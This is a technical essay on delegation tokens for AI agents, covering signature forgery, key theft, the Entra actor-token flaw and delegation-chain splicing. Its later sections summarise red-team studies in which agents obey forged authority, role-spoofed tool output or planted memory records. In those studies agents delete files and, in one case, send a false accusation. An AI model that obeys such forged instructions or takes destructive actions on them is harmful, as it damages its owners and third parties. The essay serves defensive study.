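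Suppose an attacker who controls the purchasing agent raises the limit in D-1 from $5,000 to $50,000. The edit itself is easy. Tokens carry their payload in base64url, an encoding that anyone can reverse, and a payload with only the limit in it would change like this:

```
{"limit":5000}     eyJsaW1pdCI6NTAwMH0
{"limit":50000}    eyJsaW1pdCI6NTAwMDB9
```

The attacker leaves the signature as it was. With RS256, the issuer's public key consists of two numbers, *n* and *e*, and its private key is a third number, *d*. The issuer computes a hash *h* of the header and payload and turns it into the signature *s*. The verifier computes the hash again from the text it received and checks that it matches. Without the padding that real systems add to the hash, the two calculations are

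$$s=h^{d}\bmod n,\qquad s^{e}\bmod n\overset{?}{=}h$$

As an example with small numbers, let *n* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, and let the hash of the original text be 2. The signature is 2⁷ mod 33 = 29. The payment service calculates 29³ mod 33 = 2, which matches the hash, so the original text passes.

The edited text has a different hash, say 14. The signature is still 29, so the service's calculation still gives 2, which doesn't match the new hash, and the service refuses the payment. The only signature that would pass is 20, because 20³ mod 33 = 14. Finding it means calculating 14⁷ mod 33, which requires the private number 7. Anyone could guess 7 in this small example, but in practice *n* has more than 600 digits, and nobody can feasibly work out the private number *d* from the public key.

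The mismatch shows only that the text and the signature don't belong together. The service can't tell from it which field changed, what the limit used to be, or whether someone tampered with the token, since a program that accidentally cuts off the last few characters causes the same failure.

### A stolen signing key

Now suppose the attacker has copied the private key from the authorization server. Using *d* = 7, the attacker calculates the signature 20 and attaches it to the $50,000 version, and the payment service accepts it. The attacker can also write an entirely new delegation from Alice or the company's chief executive. The six steps can't detect these forgeries, even when followed carefully, because each token carries a valid signature made with the issuer's key.

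Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe the result as "virtually unfettered access" to the connected systems. Galluzzo also said, in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect. The SolarWinds attack involved forged login assertions, which are signed statements much like tokens.

For all but low-risk federal systems, the NIST draft requires hardware-based protection for the signing key, such as a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key. This stops an attacker from copying the key and using it elsewhere, but an attacker who has taken over the authorization server can still use the device to sign data.

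The payment service can also catch some forgeries by going back to the issuer. In what Galluzzo and Regenscheid call back-channel presentation, the agent hands over only a short reference, which the service uses to fetch the token directly from the authorization server. If a thief signed a token elsewhere, the server has no entry for it, so the service can't fetch it. The service must call the server for each token, which gives up one of the main conveniences of signatures, that a verifier can check them without contacting the issuer. For a service that moves up to $5,000 at a time, the extra call seems worth it.

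### Key rotation and stale caches

If a theft goes unnoticed, the thief can keep forging tokens for as long as verifiers accept the key. Issuers therefore replace their signing keys at intervals, which is called *rotation*. The NIST draft recommends these maximum periods of use:

| Where the key is used | Maximum period |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider, one key for several tenants | 30 days |
| Cloud provider, a separate key for each tenant | 3 months |
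| An organisation's own system, with its own keys | 1 year |

The period is shorter when a single theft would expose more organisations. These figures are still proposals from a draft that NIST published on 22 December 2025. NIST asked reviewers specifically about the lengths, and comments closed on 30 January 2026.

An issuer that changes its signing key has to let the old and new keys overlap, because agents still hold tokens signed with the old key and verifiers may not yet have the new one. It publishes its public keys as a list at a fixed web address. *Rotate signing keys*, from Auth0, a company that runs login services, describes the usual arrangement. Auth0 signs with one key at a time, but its list always includes the next key and may include the previous one. Tokens signed with the previous key stay valid until the customer revokes that key, so rotation alone does not stop a thief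 who has it. After a known theft, the customer has to revoke the key at once, even though genuine tokens signed with it will also fail, including Alice's D-1, which the server would have to issue again.

Verifiers usually keep a copy of the key list so that they don't have to download it for every request. Suppose the payment service last fetched the list at 06:00, and at 10:00 the authorization server switches to a new key that isn't in that copy. The service then rejects genuine delegations issued after 10:00 because it doesn't have the key to verify them. Someone reading its error messages could mistake these rejections for a large number of forgeries.

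Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, has behaved this way. *Troubleshooting*, a support article from SecureAuth, whose login product connects to Entra ID, explains that Entra ID kept using its stored key list after a customer updated the signing certificate. Users then got an error that the token had "failed signature validation". A related article, *Updating signing certificate causes interruption in Entra ID Custom Controls*, shows the fuller message, which includes the reason, "the key was not found".

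The reason a signature check failed is useful because a missing key often means a stale key list, whereas a mismatch under a known key means that the text or the signature has changed. The delegation system in *Error Codes* has one code for an issuer whose key it can't find and another for an invalid signature. When the payment service meets an unknown key identifier, it should fetch the list again from the usual address and retry once. It should also limit how often it does this, or an attacker could keep it busy by sending invented identifiers.

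A stale list can also cause the opposite error. If the company removes a stolen key at 10:00, a payment service with the 06:00 list will keep accepting the thief's forgeries until it refreshes the list. Microsoft tells developers to handle key changes automatically because it changes its keys periodically and could change them immediately in an emergency. Once every verifier has the new list, a token with a retired key's identifier points to either a misconfigured program or an attempt at misuse, and Galluzzo and Regenscheid suggest watching for such tokens.

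### The Microsoft Entra actor-token flaw

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that Microsoft had left out several of these checks in Entra ID, the service organisations use to manage user accounts and access to Microsoft's cloud. A token from a test tenant let him act as any user in another tenant, including its Global Admins, who control everything in it. Mollema (2025) explains in *One Token to rule them all* that the flaw probably exposed every Entra tenant in the world except those in separate national clouds.

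The case involved delegation, though not to AI agents. Microsoft's mail service, Exchange, sometimes acts in other Microsoft services on a user's behalf. It gets a signed "actor token", which shows that Exchange may act for users. Exchange then places this token inside an unsigned outer token that identifies the user. This is as if the authorization server signed a statement that the purchasing agent may act for employees, and the agent could add the employee's name afterwards, without a signature covering it.

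The signature on the inner token was genuine and the receiving service accepted it, but it did not cover the user's identity. Anyone who held one actor token could therefore impersonate any user at the service for which Microsoft had issued it. This was by design, but it conflicts with the IETF guidance, which reserves unsigned tokens for cases where something else protects their contents. Here, the inner token's signature did not protect the contents of the unsigned outer token.

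A missing tenant check turned a risky design into a worldwide flaw. The inner token contained the ID of the tenant where Microsoft had issued it, and the outer token contained the ID of the tenant whose data the caller wanted. Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing Entra, did not reject the request when the two differed. Requiring them to match would have confined each token to its own tenant.

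Other safeguards that might have limited the damage were also missing. An actor token was valid for 24 hours and could not be revoked, while the NIST draft generally recommends a lifetime of at most one hour. Actor tokens also bypassed Conditional Access, the rules customers use to restrict logins, so no setting would have protected an organisation. Microsoft did not log when it issued actor tokens. Azure AD Graph did not log individual requests either, so someone could have read a tenant's user details, settings and stored disk-encryption recovery keys without leaving a trace there.

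Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft opened a case the same day. On 15 July it asked Mollema to stop testing. It released a fix worldwide on 17 July and confirmed on 23 July that the problem was resolved. On 6 August it also stopped issuing actor tokens for Azure AD Graph to applications that requested them with their own stored credentials, so only Microsoft's internal services could still get them. Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), published on 4 September, recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 with the maximum severity score of 10. Mollema published the details on 17 September.

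Microsoft found no abuse of the flaw in its internal telemetry. This is somewhat reassuring, but customers can't confirm it because there are no logs that would show someone reading their data. SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise* reports that Microsoft told customers in its notice that they didn't need to take any action. They didn't need to do anything to get the fix, but customers who wanted to know whether anyone had used the flaw still had to investigate.

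Changes to a tenant, unlike reads, usually left an entry in its audit log. The entry combined the impersonated administrator's user name with the display name of the service, such as "Office 365 Exchange Online", which a person's account would not normally have. Mollema and fellow researchers Fabian Bader and Olaf Hartong used this mismatch to write a detection rule that searches for changes by a user whose display name is that of Exchange or one of four other Microsoft products.

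The rule skips operations on groups, because Exchange legitimately uses actor tokens to create groups for people, and it skips one routine directory setting. It would therefore miss an attacker who changed only group memberships, and it would also miss one who only read data. The rule works only because of an accident in how Entra wrote its log. If a system recorded the actor and the principal in separate fields, as a delegation token does, an administrator could search for the same activity directly.

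## Checking that the caller is the agent named in the delegation

The copy of D-2 that the travel-booking agent found in a shared log passes every signature check, so the payment service also has to check that the caller is the agent named in D-2.

Tokens reach the wrong program in many ways. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews five incidents from 2025 and 2026 involving the credentials of coding agents and developers. In one, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by using the AI assistants already installed there to search for secrets. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools. The analysis found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which generally work for anyone who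 has a copy.

### Proof of possession

One method for OAuth tokens is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, in which the agent signs a small proof for each request:

1. The payment agent creates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It requests a token and sends its public key in a signed proof. The authorization server checks the proof and writes a hash of the public key into the token.
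3. For each call to the payment service, the agent signs a new proof. This contains the type of request, the service's address, the time, a random identifier and a hash of the token. The agent sends the proof and its public key along with the token.
4. The payment service verifies the token, then verifies the proof with the enclosed public key. It also checks that the hash of this key matches the one in the token.
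5. It checks that the proof is recent, belongs to this address and this token, and has an identifier that the service hasn't seen before.

The travel-booking agent fails at step 4. It can sign a proof with its own key, but that key's hash doesn't match the one in the delegation. Software that skipped this comparison would accept a proof from anyone, because each proof includes its own public key.

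DPoP doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the invoice, so a thief who copied a token and a fresh proof could attach both to a different invoice. Remembering the identifiers in step 5 prevents this if the original request has already arrived, so a payment service shouldn't skip remembering them to save storage.

The agent can use a *client certificate* instead. It presents the certificate when it opens an encrypted connection and signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key. The token contains a hash of the certificate, and the payment service checks that it matches the certificate the agent presented. This covers everything sent over the connection, including the invoice, without a new proof for each request. But the company has to issue and renew a certificate for every agent. Many companies also end the encrypted connection at a gateway in front of their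 services, so the payment service doesn't receive the agent's certificate directly. The gateway then has to pass on the certificate's details, and the service has to make sure that only the gateway can supply them.

Neither method detects a copied key or a confused deputy. In another of Ganesan's incidents, a malicious post in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to use its own token to read private repositories and publish their contents.

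### The intended recipient

A service must also check that a token is meant for it. The token's "aud" (audience) field names the service that should accept it. When one issuer serves several recipients, the guidance by Sheffer and colleagues requires this field, and a service must reject a token if the field is missing or does not name that service.

Suppose the purchasing agent uses an invoice-reading tool and sends it a token that names the tool as the recipient. The tool needs to query the payment service to check whether the company has already paid an invoice. MCP's authorization rules forbid the tool from passing on the agent's token, even though that would be the easiest way to make the query.

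If the invoice reader forwards the purchasing agent's token to the payment service, and the payment service checks the token's intended recipient, it will reject the token because it was issued for the invoice reader. A developer might fix the error by turning off the check. The payment service would then accept tokens meant for any tool in the company, and an attacker who took over one tool could use the tokens of every agent that called it. The payment service's log would also show the purchasing agent as the caller, although the request came from the invoice reader. Requiring proof of possession also prevents the invoice reader from using the forwarded token, because it doesn't have the agent's key.

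The tool should instead exchange the token for a new one that names the payment service as the recipient and the tool as the current actor. The authorization server can then limit the new token to reading payment records.

### What counts as the same agent

An employee who learns a new skill is still the same person, but it is less clear what counts as the same agent. The company might run ten copies of the payment agent during a busy week, update its code or switch it to another language model. If Alice delegated to "the payment agent", she may have meant to include all ten copies but not the new model.

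Ramil and colleagues point out that copies of an agent started from the same release share a model hash, so the hash identifies only the group. Giving each copy its own key distinguishes them and lets the company shut off one without the others. The delegation then has to name either each copy's key or a group that the copies belong to. In an example from a discussion on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, the token is for "agent-x-service" but the caller is "agent-x-instance-47". The names don't match, so the server needs a list of the copies that belong to each service.

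A company can tie an agent's identity to several things, and each detects a different change:

| Identity tied to | Detects | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key in software | A caller without the key | A copied key, or new code or a new model using the same key | One signature per request |
| A running workload | A program started in the wrong place or under the wrong account | A new model that the program reaches over the network | A trusted component on every machine that runs agents |
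| A hash of the code, tools or model | An altered version or an added tool | Which copy is calling | New approval after every change |
| A key in hardware | Use of a stolen credential on another machine | A program on the same machine that gets the hardware to sign | Suitable hardware and a new registration when the agent moves |

The best-known standard for workload identity is SPIFFE. When a program requests an identity, a trusted component on the machine checks details such as its user account and its container (the package it runs in). If these match a registered entry, the program gets a short-lived certificate. The agent therefore doesn't have to store a permanent secret, which is the kind of credential the Nx attack collected. But Ramil and colleagues note that SPIFFE establishes which machine or container is running, not which model. If the payment agent calls a model over the internet,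 the provider could replace the model without changing the container.

### Detecting a changed tool or model

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a certificate that includes the model's provider, name and version, and a hash of the agent's full list of tools. In one example, an agent approved to write and test code later adds a web browser from a plugin store. Its key hasn't changed, so an ordinary certificate would remain valid. Under the proposed scheme, the hash of its current tools no longer matches the certificate, and the agent loses access until someone approves the new list. Verification takes about 97 microseconds, so the main burden is the repeated approvals.

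The result depends on where the verifier gets the agent's current tool list. A compromised agent could report its old tools, so the list has to come from outside the agent. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the public description, so the code behind it could change without changing the hash.

Checking the model is harder because a version name doesn't show which model produced an answer. Zhou's software method runs the declared model again on the recorded input and compares the two answers. If a substitute passes all of *n* independent checks, then with confidence 1 − *α* the share of similar inputs on which it would fail is at most

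$$\epsilon = 1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

If the caller passes all 200 checks, we can say with 99% confidence that its answers differ from the named agent's at most 2.3% of the time. This is useful against a cheap substitute that often gives different answers, but much less so against a careful attacker. A model that misdirected one invoice in a thousand would pass all 200 checks about 82% of the time, since 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

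The comparison can also miss a substituted model. In Zhou's tests of nine models, repeated answers from the same model scored between 0.169 (Kimi K2.5) and 0.987 (Claude Haiku 4.5), where 1 means identical text. Zhou sets the pass mark for prose at 0.10. Answers from different providers' models averaged 0.114. Zhou describes this as well below the pass mark, but it is above it, so a substitute with an average score would pass on this measure. Zhou also uses three other similarity measures and flags an answer that falls short on any of the four. This should help, but the method is still weak evidence for agents that mostly write prose.

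Stronger methods exist. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area and sign a statement about what they loaded there, although most companies that rent a model over the internet don't have access to this. Zhou also describes a system that proves mathematically that the registered program ran, but it takes about 120 seconds per interaction. That delay could be acceptable for a large settlement but not for hundreds of small invoices.

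### Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's design combines a hardware key with explicit human approval. It adapts passkeys, which are login keys that a phone or laptop keeps in secure hardware. Each passkey works only for the site where the user created it. A person normally has to approve each use of a passkey, so an agent can't use one by itself.

The design puts the agent's keys in a separate program, the authenticator, with a different key for each service. Alice uses her own passkey to sign a mandate that names the agent's key, the services and actions it may use, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry time. When the agent wants to pay an invoice, the process works like this:

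1. The payment service sends a fresh challenge.
2. The software that launched the agent supplies the service's address from the live connection. The language model can't choose the address, so hidden text can't make it obtain a signature for another site.
3. The authenticator checks the mandate. If the action needs approval, Alice sees that exact action on her phone and signs it.
4. The authenticator signs a record with the address, challenge, mandate, action and a counter that increases each time.
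5. The service verifies all this and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key through DPoP.

The record also contains one of four assurance levels. The lowest is a key kept in ordinary software, and the highest is a key kept in hardware that also isolates the agent's code. The payment service could require a key kept in a separate security chip for small invoices, and Alice's approval for any new payee. If an agent moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud copy gets a new key and a mandate no wider than the original.

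If the counter fails to increase, the service treats this as a sign that the key was copied and revokes the credential. A legitimate agent could also lose its credential this way, because two simultaneous requests may arrive in the wrong order. To prevent this, a company would need to process the requests in sequence or allow some overlap.

Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so no one has measured its speed or how carefully people read the approval prompts. The greatest technical weakness is malware on the agent's machine, which can't copy the key but can ask the authenticator for a signature. The authenticator is supposed to refuse any program that it didn't launch, but most desktop operating systems can't reliably prove which program made a request, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. Approval on a separate phone still protects the payments for which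 Alice required it.

### Current, earlier and permitted actors

Once the payment service knows who is calling, it can compare the caller with the current actor in the token's "act" claim. Another claim, "may_act", names who is allowed to become the actor. Alice's original token might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "may_act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
}
```

The purchasing agent sends this token to the authorization server along with a token identifying itself. The server checks that the second token belongs to the agent in "may_act", then issues a new token with the purchasing agent in "act". If the travel-booking agent tried the same exchange, the server should refuse. But RFC 8693 doesn't require tokens to include "may_act", so this limit may be missing from many exchanges.

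Neither claim limits what the actor may do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that recording each step of a chain doesn't narrow the permissions at each step. A token can also let an agent read documents and send email without forbidding it to email a confidential document to an outsider.

A2A is a protocol through which agents find each other and hand over tasks. *A2ABreak* (2026) reports that the protocol doesn't show a credential provider which person started a task or which agents passed it on. The paper recommends carrying both in a signed token, such as one from OAuth token exchange. A2A also lets agents advertise skills that nobody has verified, so the purchasing agent could choose a malicious "payment specialist" and give it a valid delegation. Every check of the caller would then pass, because the malicious agent is the one named in the delegation.

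### Delegation chain splicing

Token exchange can also record a misleading chain. In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya, in *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, described to the IETF's OAuth list how an agent could combine two genuine tokens from different tasks. Suppose the company has these two chains:

```
Alice -> purchasing agent -> payment agent
Bob -> trip-planning agent -> travel-booking agent
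```

Alice's chain starts with a limit of $5,000 per invoice. Bob's chain allows $300 per booking. The payment service lets only the travel-booking agent pay foreign accounts, because that agent often books hotels abroad.

An attacker who controls the purchasing agent sends the authorization server two inputs. One is the token that lets the purchasing agent act for Alice. The other is a token that identifies the travel-booking agent, which the attacker has copied from a log. The server verifies each signature and finds nothing wrong. RFC 8693 doesn't require it to check that the tokens belong to the same task, so it issues this:

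```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "limit": 5000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "travel-booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The authorization server's signature on this token is genuine, but the token combines Alice's $5,000 limit with the travel-booking agent's right to pay abroad. Nobody gave any agent both, and the travel-booking agent never took part.

For proof of possession to stop the attacker from using the token, the server must tie the token to the travel-booking agent's registered key. If the server instead ties it to the key of whoever requested the exchange, the purchasing agent can use the token.

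Chhaya also considers an attacker who controls both agents. The travel-booking agent can then sign in normally and hand over a fresh token. The purchasing agent really has passed Alice's authority to the travel-booking agent, so the history is accurate about who took part, but nobody permitted the transfer.

Chhaya worked from the text of the standard, with help from the AI models Claude and Gemini, and reports no test against a real authorization server. The mechanism follows from what the standard leaves out, but some products may have added their own checks.

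### Are earlier actors only "informational"?

The most obvious objection is that RFC 8693 already treats earlier actors as "informational only", so a false history should not give anyone access.

Chhaya replies that people use this information anyway. Auditors read it to find out who was responsible for an action, and hospitals must keep reliable logs under US health-privacy law. Companies may also use it to check whether a person took part or how many agents passed on the authority. These uses can affect access even if they aren't called access control.

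A stronger answer is that the false entry in the example above is the travel-booking agent, which is the *current* actor, and the standard explicitly allows the payment service to rely on the current actor. Ignoring the earlier actors would therefore not prevent the foreign payment. One of Chhaya's own scenarios is similar. A release manager's build agent creates a chain that ends with an agent for emergency changes to live systems, and so avoids the approvals that such changes normally need.

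Chhaya anticipates two other objections. The first is that everybody has to trust the authorization server, but here the server follows the standard and a dishonest agent supplies the mismatched inputs. The second is that leaving individual steps unsigned lets a company hide some of them for privacy. Chhaya suggests that the server sign a statement when it removes a step, so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from a false chain.

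Replying on the list, Ayesha Dissanayaka, who was working on a related draft for AI agents, agreed there was a gap but objected to fixing the whole chain in advance, because an agent often learns which helpers it needs only during the task. Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services argued on 12 March that each authorization server should decide according to its own risks, and that the standard might need more guidance but not more mandatory rules. Lombardo also rejected Chhaya's comparison with the Entra flaw, which came from an unsigned token and a missing tenant check. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than first presented.

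Chhaya then narrowed the request, asking that the specifications at least name these attacks so that developers consider them, which seems a reasonable minimum. Chhaya knew of no mainstream authorization server that checked delegation chains for consistency, and thought this was because nobody had told developers to check.

### Testing the remedies

**Permitted actors.** If the token that lets the purchasing agent act for Alice names only the payment agent in "may_act", the server refuses to add the travel-booking agent. This rule is simple and stops the attack in the example. But the server checks only the new actor's identity, not whether its token came from the same task. The rule is also awkward when the purchasing agent can't predict which helper it will need.

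**Continuity checks.** Dissanayaka suggested requiring the recipient of the first token to match the agent identified by the second. The attacker could then not combine a token addressed to the purchasing agent with the travel-booking agent's token, but might get around this by first asking the server for a version of Alice's token addressed to the travel-booking agent. The server therefore has to decide whether to allow each new delegation before it issues such a token, either by applying a policy or by asking Alice.

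Matching names may not be enough when one agent works for several people. Suppose the purchasing agent also works for Bob and has passed some of Bob's authority to the travel-booking agent. The genuine records "Alice to purchasing agent" and "purchasing agent to travel-booking agent" would join without a gap, even though the second belongs to Bob. *SentinelAgent* (2026) adds a hash of the previous record to each new one:

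$$\mathrm{recipient}_i=\mathrm{sender}_{i+1},\qquad \mathrm{parent\ hash}_{i+1}=H(\mathrm{record}_i)$$

The second record contains the hash of Bob's delegation, so it fails when someone attaches it to Alice's.

The payment service could compare each chain with a list of delegations that the company keeps separately. If that list only copied what the authorization server issues, the server would add the false chain to it when issuing the token, and the later check would pass. Chhaya's suggestion to register a hash of every completed chain has the same weakness. To be useful, the list needs an entry made before the exchange, such as Alice's approval of the travel-booking agent.

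Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that each agent sign its own step. An agent enters the chain only when it acts toward another service, not when it receives a token. The authorization server first confirms the agent's identity and checks that the incoming token was meant for it. In the stronger versions of the proposal, the agent also signs the chain it can see, and the server links this signature to the earlier steps. A token from a log would not be enough, because the attacker would also need the travel-booking agent's private key. The draft expires on 17 December 2026.

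The signed receipts that McGuinness proposes show which issuer added each actor, not whether the caller is the agent named in the delegation. In the splicing example, the company's own server added the travel-booking agent, so a receipt could be accurate even though the payment was unauthorized.

Now suppose that an attacker controls the payment agent, which is allowed to act for Alice, and can use its key:

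| Remedy | Token copied from the travel-booking agent | Compromised payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| "may_act" | Refused if the travel-booking agent is not on the list | Accepted, because the payment agent is on the list |
| Continuity checks | Refused if the server also controls new delegations | Accepted, because its chain is continuous |
| Separate record of delegations | Refused if nobody approved this delegation beforehand | Accepted, because Alice's chain is genuine |
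| Signature by each agent | Refused without the travel-booking agent's key | Accepted, because the attacker can sign |

None of the remedies detects this attacker, who has the right key and a real delegation. The $500 limit in D-2 still applies, and the company can require a person to approve new payees. Signed steps help investigators establish whose key was used, but not whether the agent or an intruder used it. Prasad and colleagues also acknowledge that their proposal can't prevent every invalid token if an agent colludes with its authorization server.

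The standards are still unsettled. In November 2026 the IETF's OAuth mailing list was discussing a new draft on "agent passports" and delegation receipts, and a side meeting at that month's IETF conference was about tokens whose authority narrows as agents pass them on. McGuinness's actor profile, a draft submitted to the IETF, works with DPoP and client certificates but leaves each company to decide which agents may act for whom.

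## How language models respond to false claims of authority

The payment service can require tokens and keys, but the purchasing agent also receives plain text. A chat message, an email, a stored note or a tool's output may name Alice as its source, and the language model has to respond to it. If the model accepts a false claim, the agent may use its own valid delegation on the impostor's behalf, making the agent a confused deputy.

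Agents did poorly in early tests. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gave teams of four agents 50 harmful requests, each with a sentence attributing it to someone in authority, and tested ten older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When agents could choose whom to hand work to, the attack succeeded in 82% of runs on average. In another experiment, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them. These agents were easy to misuse, but the design of *TAMAS* doesn't show how much the claim of authority contributed, because nobody ran the same requests without it. In a centrally coordinated configuration, other harmful instructions with no such claim succeeded about as often.

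### The owner's name in a new channel

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks. The agents had email accounts, stored memory and access to the chat service Discord, and they could run commands on their own virtual machines. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris.

Another researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other people. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" in the same channel and tried again. Ash still refused, because Discord gives each account a permanent user ID and the ID had not changed.

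Next, the researcher opened a new private channel under the name "Chris". Ash could not access the earlier conversation from that channel and accepted the impostor as its owner. At the impostor's request, Ash began preparing a shutdown, changed its name, reassigned administrative access and deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people. In a later test, a researcher used the same method to make Ash email its contacts a false accusation against a named person. Several participants asked about the message within minutes.

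The user ID would have exposed the impostor in the new channel too, if Ash had known which ID belonged to Chris. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's ID to the agent's instructions. That would probably have stopped this attack, but these agents could edit their own instruction files, so anyone who won Ash's trust in some other way could have persuaded it to replace the ID. It would be safer for a separate program to store the owner's ID and compare it with the sender's ID.

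This case shows that the attack can work, but one success against one agent is not enough to estimate how often it does. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate an owner before someone succeeded. Another agent refused more than 14 variations of fake administrator tags. Two agents running Claude Opus 4.6 rejected an email from a supposed "real owner", who said that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. But they then checked the story by sending a question to the Discord account that had supposedly been stolen, and an impostor in control of it would have given the same reassuring answer.

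### One forged record on 45 endpoints

In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) repeated one attack at least 150 times on each of 45 endpoints (models as available under particular names) to measure how often it succeeded. A 46th endpoint returned only errors. Each agent had a tool for deleting files and a memory with two conflicting records. One was an instruction to preserve a project directory, and the other was a forged instruction, with marks of high authority, to delete it. The operator's standing instructions were to consult the memory, and they did not prohibit deletion.

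| Trials in which the agent called the delete tool | Endpoints | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 98–100% | 18 | Include GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout |
| 9–77% | 5 | o3, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 0% | 22 | All eight Claude models, six Gemini 3-series models, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 Chat, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-R1 |

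DeepSeek-R1's result of zero is uninformative because the model made no tool calls. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never deleted anything when the same order came without the marks of authority, so the false claim caused their deletions.

The other 0% results apply to one fixed wording. GPT-5.5 refused that wording every time but obeyed calmer versions in 81% to 100% of trials. It also obeyed a routine request with no claim of authority in 84% of trials, so it apparently refused the original wording because of its alarming style. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of obedience rose from 0% to 75% with a calmer wording, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0% to 69% when the instruction appeared among ordinary tasks.

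An adaptive attacker looks for such weaknesses by rewriting the attack after each failure. Leong used a language model to automate this. Within 50 queries, it found a version that always got past the strongest single prompt-based defence for GPT-4.1-mini. It failed against Claude Sonnet 5 in 900 queries. That is encouraging, but GPT-4.1-mini rewrote those attacks, and a more capable model might have succeeded.

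The measured rate also depends heavily on what counts as a success. In a further test with 50 varied wordings on 29 endpoints, the average was 1.2% under the rule Leong had fixed in advance, which counted a deletion only if the agent named the protected directory. Many agents named the directory above it. Counting those calls raises the average to 12.9%, and counting every deletion raises it to 20.2%. The 12.9% figure is probably the best guide to the harm, because deleting a directory normally deletes everything inside it. However, Leong chose the rule behind that figure after seeing the data, and the deletions were simulated. Under the same rule, endpoints differed widely. GPT-4o-mini deleted the protected files in 80% of trials, and eight endpoints never did.

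Even a careful test may not stay valid for long. Given the same instructions and attack, GPT-4.1 called the delete tool in 16 of 74 trials on one of the provider's server configurations and in 1 of 126 on another. A customer usually can't choose which configuration handles a request.

### Requests with no claim of authority

Sometimes the attacker didn't need to claim authority. Leong gave ten endpoints a memory record that looked like a casual message from a colleague with no stated rank. The message asked for the directory to be deleted and said it held only old scratch files. This time the memory contained no instruction to preserve anything. All ten endpoints called the delete tool, eight of them in all 150 trials, o3 in 132 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 71. When the record claimed high authority, six of the ten had called it in at most 40 of 150 trials.

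The agents broke no rule by doing this, and a helpful assistant might reasonably clear out old files when asked. But the message came from the agents' memory, and they could not tell who had written it. An attacker who can write to that memory may therefore be more likely to succeed with a polite request than with a false title.

False authority has more effect when a rule forbids the requested action. In another control, the standing instructions gave the assistant read-only access, and a user asked for a deletion. The assistant made a deletion call in 53 of 150 trials when a record claimed that its permissions had been temporarily raised, but in none when the record gave only a good reason for the deletion. GPT-4.1-mini complied with the false claim in all 50 of its trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 of 50 and GPT-5.5 in none, so the effect may be confined to weaker models.

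### Tool output that imitates the user

An attacker can also make text from a tool look like a message from the user. A language model receives the conversation as a single stream, with special markers that separate the messages and show whether each came from the user, a tool or the model. An attacker can't put the real markers in outside text but can imitate them with ordinary characters.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) measured how well role spoofing works on office tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. For each model, they drew over a hundred random pairs of tasks, in which the user asked for one task and the attacker wanted the other. Models sometimes refuse such tasks even when the user asks for them, so the researchers compared the attack with a direct request.

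| Model | Did the task when the user asked | Did it when tool output imitated the user | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |

Most of these models obeyed the imitation almost as often as the real user. For Claude Opus 5, the excess over 100% is within the margin of error. In a simpler test with harmless tasks, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

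In the main tests, the attacker could insert any characters into the tool's output, which made the attack easier. The researchers repeated the tests on two models with stricter output formats. GPT-5.4 still obeyed the imitated user more than 80% as often as the real one. Claude Opus 5 resisted the imitation in one common format, but in another it obeyed the imitated user 84% as often as the real one. Changing the format may help, but a company would have to test each combination of model and format.

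Edelman and colleagues trace the failure to two shortcuts. Models infer the sender from the style of a passage, and they trust text that merely looks like a marker. Training Qwen3.5-27B to resist fake markers left it just as vulnerable to misleading style, and training against misleading style helped only slightly with fake markers.

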